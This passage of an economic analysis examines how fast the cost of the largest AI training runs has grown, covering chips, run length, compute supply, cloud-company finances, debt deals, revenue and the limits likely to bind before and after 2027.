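The comparison is rough because the turbine and accelerator figures measure physical size, not cost, which rose more slowly as each megawatt or electronvolt became cheaper. Three cases are also too few to show how often the largest units level off, and a different selection could make continued straight-line growth look more or less likely. Oil tankers, for instance, reached their maximum size around 1980, while the largest container ships have kept growing.

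Still, training costs have grown much faster than the largest units in any of the three industries, none of which came close to growing 2.4-fold every year. Training costs have risen about 800-fold in less than eight years, while the largest steam turbine took seventy years to grow 260-fold. Training costs could grow this fast partly because they started out tiny relative to the budgets of the companies paying for them, but they take up a larger share of those budgets every year.

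### Is AI too new, or too different?

A common reply is that AI is still early on its adoption curve. ChatGPT was released about four years ago, and very few homes had electricity at the equivalent stage. Much of the benefit of electricity came when firms reorganised their work around it, and the McKinsey result suggests that most firms have not yet done this with AI. If so, AI revenue could still grow a lot, and developers could pay for much larger runs than they do now.

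This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks demand for AI is close to saturation. But slow adoption also hurts developers, who pay for training long before most customers arrive. Railway and fibre-optic builders were right that use would keep growing, but many of their investors lost money because it didn't grow soon enough. Being early on the curve therefore makes high eventual spending more plausible, but it doesn't make an interruption along the way less likely.

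Another reply is that AI, unlike electricity, can help with the research that improves it. Baily and colleagues call a technology that makes research more efficient an "invention of a method of invention". They expect such inventions to raise productivity growth for longer than a light bulb would, because they keep lowering the cost of new discoveries.

Hybrid corn was also, as Griliches described it, a new method of innovating, which breeders had to apply separately in each region. The share of acreage planted with hybrids followed an S-curve and levelled off, but yields kept rising. American farmers harvested about 25 bushels of corn an acre in the mid-1930s and about 180 in recent years, thanks to better hybrids along with fertiliser and machinery. Adoption of a method of innovating can therefore level off while the method keeps producing gains for most of a century.

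AI could go further than hybrid corn because, unlike a corn hybrid, it could help develop its successor. Flight counters that "Recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption", because companies still need power, capital and time to reorganise. This argument is persuasive for the economy as a whole but weaker for training runs, because an AI developer can use its models in its own research straight away, without waiting for anyone else to adopt them.

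Even then, the result could be higher or lower training costs. If AI finds more productive ways to use computing, each dollar spent on a large run brings a bigger improvement, and developers have a reason to spend more. If it finds ways to train equally good models with much less computing, they might spend less. We can't tell from the history of other technologies which effect will be larger.

The comparisons are most useful for the years after 2030, because they suggest how fast costs might grow once the current trend ends. The 2024 trend implies that the largest run will cost $1.1 billion at the start of 2027. If growth then slowed to between the 11 per cent a year of chip factories and the 28 per cent of the early accelerators, the largest run would cost $2.5 billion to $8 billion by the start of 2035, compared with $1.2 trillion if the trend continued. If the same slowdown began in 2030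 instead, the range would be about $25 billion to $50 billion. A three-year difference in when the trend breaks therefore matters more than which of the two slower rates follows, and the historical comparisons don't show when the break will happen.

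## What drives the growth in cost, and what could end it?

Training costs have grown mainly because developers use more chips for each run and train for longer. Runs will probably stop getting longer around 2027, and the largest cloud companies already invest more than their businesses bring in. But a single run uses only a small part of a developer's budget, so most of the known limits would constrain the largest run only after 2027.

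### More chips, longer runs and better chips

Training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year and computation per dollar by a factor of 1.35 to 1.49, which implies that training costs about triple each year.

Epoch AI has split the growth in frontier compute since 2018 into three parts. Each part's share is the logarithm of its growth factor divided by the sum of the three logarithms.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 80 per cent range | Share of compute growth |
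|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 times | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

The three factors multiply to 3.6, a little below the 4.2 that Epoch AI gets by measuring compute directly, because the details missing from the database vary from model to model.

More chips and longer runs would by themselves make costs grow 2.6-fold a year. Faster chips add to the cost only if they are also more expensive. Performance per chip grew 1.41-fold a year and performance per dollar about 1.35-fold, so the price of a chip rose by roughly 4 per cent a year. Including that rise, costs grow 2.7-fold a year, within the published interval of 2.0 to 2.9.

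Hardware improves in bursts. Epoch AI reports that performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most of the spending. In a year without improvement, a developer that wants five times the compute has to pay five times as much, so costs can jump even when compute grows smoothly.

The growth in run length is less certain. The 2024 cost study estimated that runs lengthen by a factor of 1.2 a year, Epoch AI finds 1.4 for the largest language models since 2020, and the table gives 1.53. The estimates come from different sets of models, and the choice between them affects how much cost growth would slow if runs stopped getting longer.

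### The longest useful run

A developer that starts a long run commits to the chips and methods of that day, and both go out of date while the run continues. Suppose the model has to be ready on a fixed date, the run takes T years, and chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g. What the run achieves is then proportional to:

T × e^(−gT)

A longer training run gets more chip time but has to start earlier, with worse hardware and methods. The best length is 1/g years, where g is the combined continuous rate at which hardware and methods improve per year. Epoch AI assumes that each year better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold and hardware improves by a factor of 1.35. So g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, about 8.6 months.

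On current trends, the largest runs will reach that length in May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. They may have reached it already. Faster research would also lower the limit. If methods improved sixfold a year, the best length would be less than six months.

If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, cost growth would fall from 2.4 times a year to 2.0, 1.7 or 1.6, depending on which of the three estimates is right. If cost grew 1.7 times a year from May 2027, the largest run would cost about $90 billion at the start of 2035, compared with $1.2 trillion at 2.4 times a year.

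Developers can avoid this slowdown by adding chips faster, and they have room to do so. The number of chips in the largest runs, multiplied by the speed of each chip, has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year, while OpenAI's total computing power has grown by a factor of about four a year. Developers can also spread a run over several sites, or add new chips partway through.

### Shortages can raise the cost

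When chips are scarce, developers get less computation for their money, but they don't necessarily spend less. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That increase raises the cost of a $770 million run to $1 billion. On the 2024 trend, it brings the first billion-dollar run at cloud prices forward by three to four months.

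Amortised cost doesn't rise with rents in the same way. It might even fall in a shortage, because old chips keep their value for longer. The 2024 study would not show this, because it assumes a fixed rate of depreciation.

Anthropic's deal with xAI shows how much compute prices can change. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of a second site, Colossus 2. If the payment covered only Colossus 1, the rate would be $5.70 per chip-hour, and the chip-hours used to train Grok 4 would cost $1.4 billion. The true rate is lower because the payment also covers part of Colossus 2, but it is probably still well above the $2 used in most estimates.

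Memory contributes to the growth in cost. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged beside the processor, has risen from 52 per cent of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63 per cent now. If the other components cost the same as before, each chip's memory has become 57 per cent more expensive. Three companies supply most of the world's DRAM, the broader category that includes high-bandwidth memory, and the investment bank Jefferies expects tight supply to give them unusual power over prices, according to *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026).

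### Power and data centres

Electricity was only about 5 per cent of the cost of training Grok 4, so doubling its price would add only about 5 per cent to the total. Finding enough electricity in one place is harder than paying for it. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to what New York state uses, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so any that opens by the end of 2027 should already be under construction. The main risk before then is delay. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned capital expenditure for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late.

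Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2, the current record-holder, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, but two more doublings by then would bring the record to 6 million. If no one finishes a larger site first, growth in the record will have slowed.

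A billion-dollar run lasting 120 days would need only about an eighth of Colossus 2. The 2024 trend implies a $10 billion run in mid-2029. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for 1.7 million H100s for 120 days. If computation keeps getting cheaper, it would pay for about 4 million, slightly more than Hyperion is expected to have. The largest runs could therefore become too big for a single site around then, though developers could extend them or divide them among several sites.

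### How much of the world's compute is left

In May 2026, Epoch AI analyzed how long the leading developers can keep growing faster than the chip supply. Chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Installation takes time, so about 16 million were running if the delay was one quarter, or 12 million if it was two.

OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the working total. Adding xAI brings the share to 20 to 30 per cent. The AI laboratories at Google and Meta used perhaps another 15 per cent. This figure is rough because both companies also run advertising systems on their chips, and Google rents many of its chips to customers. Epoch AI's later estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100 equivalents, or 38 per cent of 16 million.

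OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled. As an illustration, the analysis supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent and keep growing a third faster than the world. The time to reach a share s is:

years = ln(s ÷ 0.20) ÷ ln(4/3)

They would reach 40 per cent after 2.4 years, in mid-2028, and 80 per cent after 4.8 years, in late 2030. If all five developers grew that fast from 38 per cent, they would use up the whole supply in about spring 2029. Neither case is a forecast, because other companies hold much of the remaining compute under long contracts and the leaders would have to outbid them for it.

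Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth in compute would then require capital expenditure on AI, already close to $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually. Chip performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.35 to 1.49 a year, so spending would have to grow by a factor of 2.7 to 3.0. Even at the lower rate, spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would reach about $20 trillion in 2030, a sixth of current world output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be possible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

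It doesn't predict that progress will stop. Constant spending would still add chips for years, and newer chips would do more computation. The cost of the largest run will probably grow more slowly. The largest cloud companies have raised their capital expenditure by about 70 per cent a year. If developers' budgets grew at that rate and the largest run kept the same share of them, its cost would grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

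Supply has grown a little more slowly since the analysis appeared. The analysis projected that the world's stock would grow about threefold again in 2026, while Epoch AI now estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips is growing 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI also notes signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. There is no sign of a pause in Google's chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of Google chips shipped by its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

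### Can the cloud companies keep paying?

Five cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so their finances largely determine the supply. In June 2026, Epoch AI compared their cash spending on property and equipment with their operating cash flow, the money their businesses generate before any investment. Spending had grown 70 per cent a year since early 2023, and cash flow 23 per cent. At those rates, spending would exceed cash flow from about the third quarter of 2026.

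The quarter's results support this. Free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, was −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet (Google's parent company), −$2.1 billion at Meta and +$18.6 billion at Microsoft, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026). Their combined free cash flow was −$26 billion. Free cash flow turned negative at Alphabet and Meta earlier than Epoch AI's trends implied, though a $5.2 billion European fine accounts for more than half of Alphabet's shortfall.

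A company with negative free cash flow must borrow, sell shares or use its savings. All three are possible for now. The five companies had raised $255 billion from investors by June, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). They have not cut back either. Analysts' forecasts of capital expenditure for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, The Next Web (2026) reports, and 王 cites an industry expectation of $1.3 trillion for 2027.

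However, investors have become less patient. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6 per cent the day after its results, the largest one-day fall in its history, and the rating agency S&P expects cash flow at the biggest spenders to take until 2029 to recover. On that forecast, the build-out will depend on outside money for two more years.

### Borrowing against future revenue

AI developers are riskier borrowers than cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic still obtained financing. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure project in the United States. Epoch AI has traced nearly $50 billion of debt for the project. Most of the debt is owed by companies that were each set up for a single deal. They own the equipment or buildings and repay lenders from the rent.

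About $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees part of the debt.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Broadcom's guarantee | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | Yes | 1 point above US Treasury bonds |
| A2 | $24 billion | Yes | 5.75% |
| B | $4.5 billion | No | 8.5% |

The remaining $15.2 billion pays for five data centres. Anthropic rents them through a company called Fluidstack, and Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

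Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. The Anthropic deal supports this for 2026 and 2027, since the money was committed before most of the company's recent revenue growth, but it is weaker evidence about later years. Lenders accepted Anthropic's risk without Broadcom's guarantee for only 13 per cent of the chip debt, and at a much higher interest rate. The companies describe the deal as the start of a programme of more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At the same price per gigawatt, the systems alone would cost nearly $700 billion, and the same level of support would expose Broadcom to more than $500 billion of losses. Broadcom and Google also sell to the AI industry, so a collapse in demand would weaken the guarantors just when lenders needed them.

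The Information takes the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck. It cites a McKinsey projection that demand for data centres could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, at a total cost approaching $7 trillion. If the five cloud companies' spending kept growing at its present rate of 70 per cent a year, from about $755 billion in 2026, they would invest $14 trillion by the end of 2030, twice McKinsey's figure.

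### What the investment has to earn

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate the productivity needed to justify the spending. The same five companies spent $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and the economists estimate they will spend $1,090 billion in 2027, or 3.4 per cent of US GDP. Investment in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5 per cent of GDP.

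They assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year. Spending of $155 billion in 2022 would then just maintain a stock of $620 billion. Total spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, which has to build a larger stock and replace a quarter of it in each of three further years. In their model, the most profitable stock is proportional to productivity, so the required rise in productivity is:

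(2,452 ÷ 620 + 1 − 0.25) ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.25) = 2.7

The AI sector would have to become 2.7 times as productive for the investment to break even. If productivity rises less than that, the companies lose money, and Wachter and Wachter warn that some could go bankrupt. They stress that the figure is what managers must believe, and that this belief could be wrong. Each company may also be building for a market that only one or two of them can win.

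More surprisingly, the model implies that the AI sector has an even chance of another spending jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Yearly investment once the stock has adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | $3,192 billion |

Without another breakthrough, the spending up to 2027 still pays off, but investment then falls by 60 per cent from its 2027 level because companies only need to replace worn-out equipment. Even two more breakthroughs support only about a third of the $9 trillion that investment would reach in 2031 if it grew by 70 per cent a year. Continued growth therefore needs a series of breakthroughs, not just a good return on the current one.

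### Martens' objection

Martens (2024) extrapolated the cost trend in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, a working paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel. If the trend continued, training a single model would cost $60 billion in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035. He thought neither the training nor the hardware for it would be affordable without a large rise in productivity.

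His figures are about the right size for the trend he extends, but several contain mistakes.

| Martens' figure | Recalculated |
|---|---|
| Costs grow 2.4 to 2.6 times, "or around 240 percent per year" | 2.4 times is a rise of 140 per cent |
| Cost rises from $60 billion to nearly $6 trillion in five years | 2.4 times a year gives $4.8 trillion; his figure needs 2.5 |
| Hardware loses 140 per cent of its value a year, and is worthless in 8.5 months | It loses 28 per cent a year |
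| Hardware for five companies costs $2.5 trillion in 2030, 7 per cent of world GDP | 1.7 per cent of GDP; 7 per cent of world investment |

The depreciation figure comes from misreading the 2024 study's rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year as 140 per cent. The mistake matters less while spending grows quickly, because most of the hardware is new anyway. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, its owners have to buy about 71 per cent of that year's stock new, compared with 100 per cent if last year's hardware were worthless. The mistake would matter much more once growth stopped, because owners would then be buying hardware only to replace what had depreciated.

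Martens also starts from higher costs than the 2024 projection does. Extending the trend from GPT-4's amortised cost of $40 million gives $37 billion at the end of 2030 and $2.9 trillion at the end of 2035. His conclusion for 2035 still holds after all these corrections, because hardware for five companies would cost $250 trillion by his method, more than the world would produce that year.

He then estimates how much productivity would have to rise to pay for $1 trillion of investment. He assumes that AI raises productivity in 90 per cent of the economy and that AI companies collect half of the gain. The GDP of the advanced economies was about $75 trillion, so a 3 per cent rise gives them:

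$75 trillion × 0.9 × 0.03 × 0.5 = $1.0 trillion

Forecasts of the gain differ so much that this formula can support almost any view. Martens cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected a gain of at most 0.5 per cent over a decade, and economists at Goldman Sachs, who expected nearly 10 per cent. By the formula, AI companies would receive about $170 billion a year under the first forecast and $3.4 trillion under the second.

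Martens presents the 3 per cent as yearly growth, but constant investment doesn't require productivity to keep growing. A single, lasting 3 per cent rise in productivity would bring AI companies $1 trillion every year, enough to cover investment of $1 trillion a year before running costs and profit. But if investment grew 2.4-fold a year, the total productivity gain needed to cover it would have to rise from 3 per cent to 7, 17 and then 41 per cent in three years. His argument therefore gives little reason to doubt that today's level of spending can continue, but strong reason to doubt that spending can grow at the same rate for many more years.

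### Revenue has grown faster than costs

The best reply to Martens is that customers have paid much more, and much sooner, than such arguments assumed. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds together the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The table compares that total with what the largest training run would cost on the 2024 trend.

| Date | Combined revenue, annualised | Largest run on the trend | Run as a share of revenue |
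|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | $80 million | 3.8% |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | $190 million | 3.0% |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | $460 million | 1.5% |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | $800 million | 0.8% |

The largest training run on the trend has become much easier to afford. Another estimate cited by You and Bye puts the whole generative AI market at about $175 billion a year in June 2026. That is already as much as Acemoglu's forecast would support for a whole decade under Martens' assumptions, although some customers may be paying for benefits they never get.

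Annualised revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year, so it exceeds the money a growing company has actually received. Anthropic's actual revenue in the second quarter was just over $11.5 billion (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*). Anthropic also counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Much of the revenue is spent on computing because each new customer needs chips too, a problem that *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) describes as structural.

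Revenue growth may already be slowing. Combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again. You and Bye suggest that revenue jumped because coding agents became good enough for everyday use, much as ChatGPT produced a jump in 2023 that faded the next year. They describe such growth as a stack of S-curves and leave open how many are still to come.

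Revenue would not have to grow very fast to pay for the trend until 2030. The largest run would then cost $15 billion. For that to be 3.8 per cent of revenue, revenue would have to be $400 billion, about four times the two companies' current revenue. By the start of 2035, the same share would require revenue of $32 trillion, around a fifth of the world economy on Martens' projection.

### Data and falling returns

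Developers will pay for larger training runs only while larger runs make better models. A shortage of text is one thing that could stop this improvement. In the formula from Kaplan and colleagues, the best amount of training data grows as model size to the power 0.74, and compute is proportional to model size times data. If compute grows 5 times a year, the data needed therefore about doubles each year. At that rate, a developer with access to ten times the text it uses now would run out in a little over three years.

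Martens describes ways around a shortage of text, such as transcribing speech and training on text written by other models, and reports that researchers disagree about whether model-written text damages the model trained on it. Reinforcement learning also helps because the model learns from its own attempts. Epoch AI notes that most of AlphaGo Zero's training compute in 2017 already went into playing games to generate data. Because generating data takes computing power, a shortage of text could make training more expensive.

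Diminishing returns are harder to avoid. Under the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues found, even a tenfold increase in compute cuts a model's error only slightly, although Martens writes that scaling brings constant returns. Similarly, Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by a steady 14 points a year since late 2024, while training compute has multiplied. So far customers have paid enough for each increase in scale to justify the next, but no one can use the scaling law to predict when that will end.

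### What could bind before the end of 2027

| Limit | When it could bind | Effect on the cost of the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce chips and memory | Already | Less computation, at a higher price |
| Loss of investors' confidence | At any time | Growth stops or reverses |
| Useful run length | Around May 2027 | Growth of 1.6 to 2.0 times a year, unless developers add chips faster |
| Size of a single site | Around 2029 | Developers divide runs among sites |
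| Leaders' share of world compute | 2028 to 2031 | Growth closer to 1.7 times a year |
| Money in the world economy | Early 2030s | Growth well below 1.7 times a year |
| Data and falling returns | Unknown | Less reason to buy larger runs |

Only the first three are likely to matter before the end of 2027. Scarcity makes a run more likely to cost a billion dollars at cloud prices, and developers can get round the limit on run length. Of the three, only a loss of confidence could cut spending sharply, and it is a real possibility now that three of the largest investors are short of cash. But it would have to be severe to prevent a billion-dollar run, which would take less than a tenth of a year's research compute at either Anthropic or OpenAI.

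The limits from 2028 onwards are much harder to avoid, because they apply to the whole industry. If the five cloud companies kept raising their capital expenditure by 70 per cent a year after 2027, it would amount to nearly a quarter of the world's investment by 2031. The largest training run could keep growing for a few years after that if its developer spent a bigger share of its budget on it, but that would leave less for the experiments that make the next model better.
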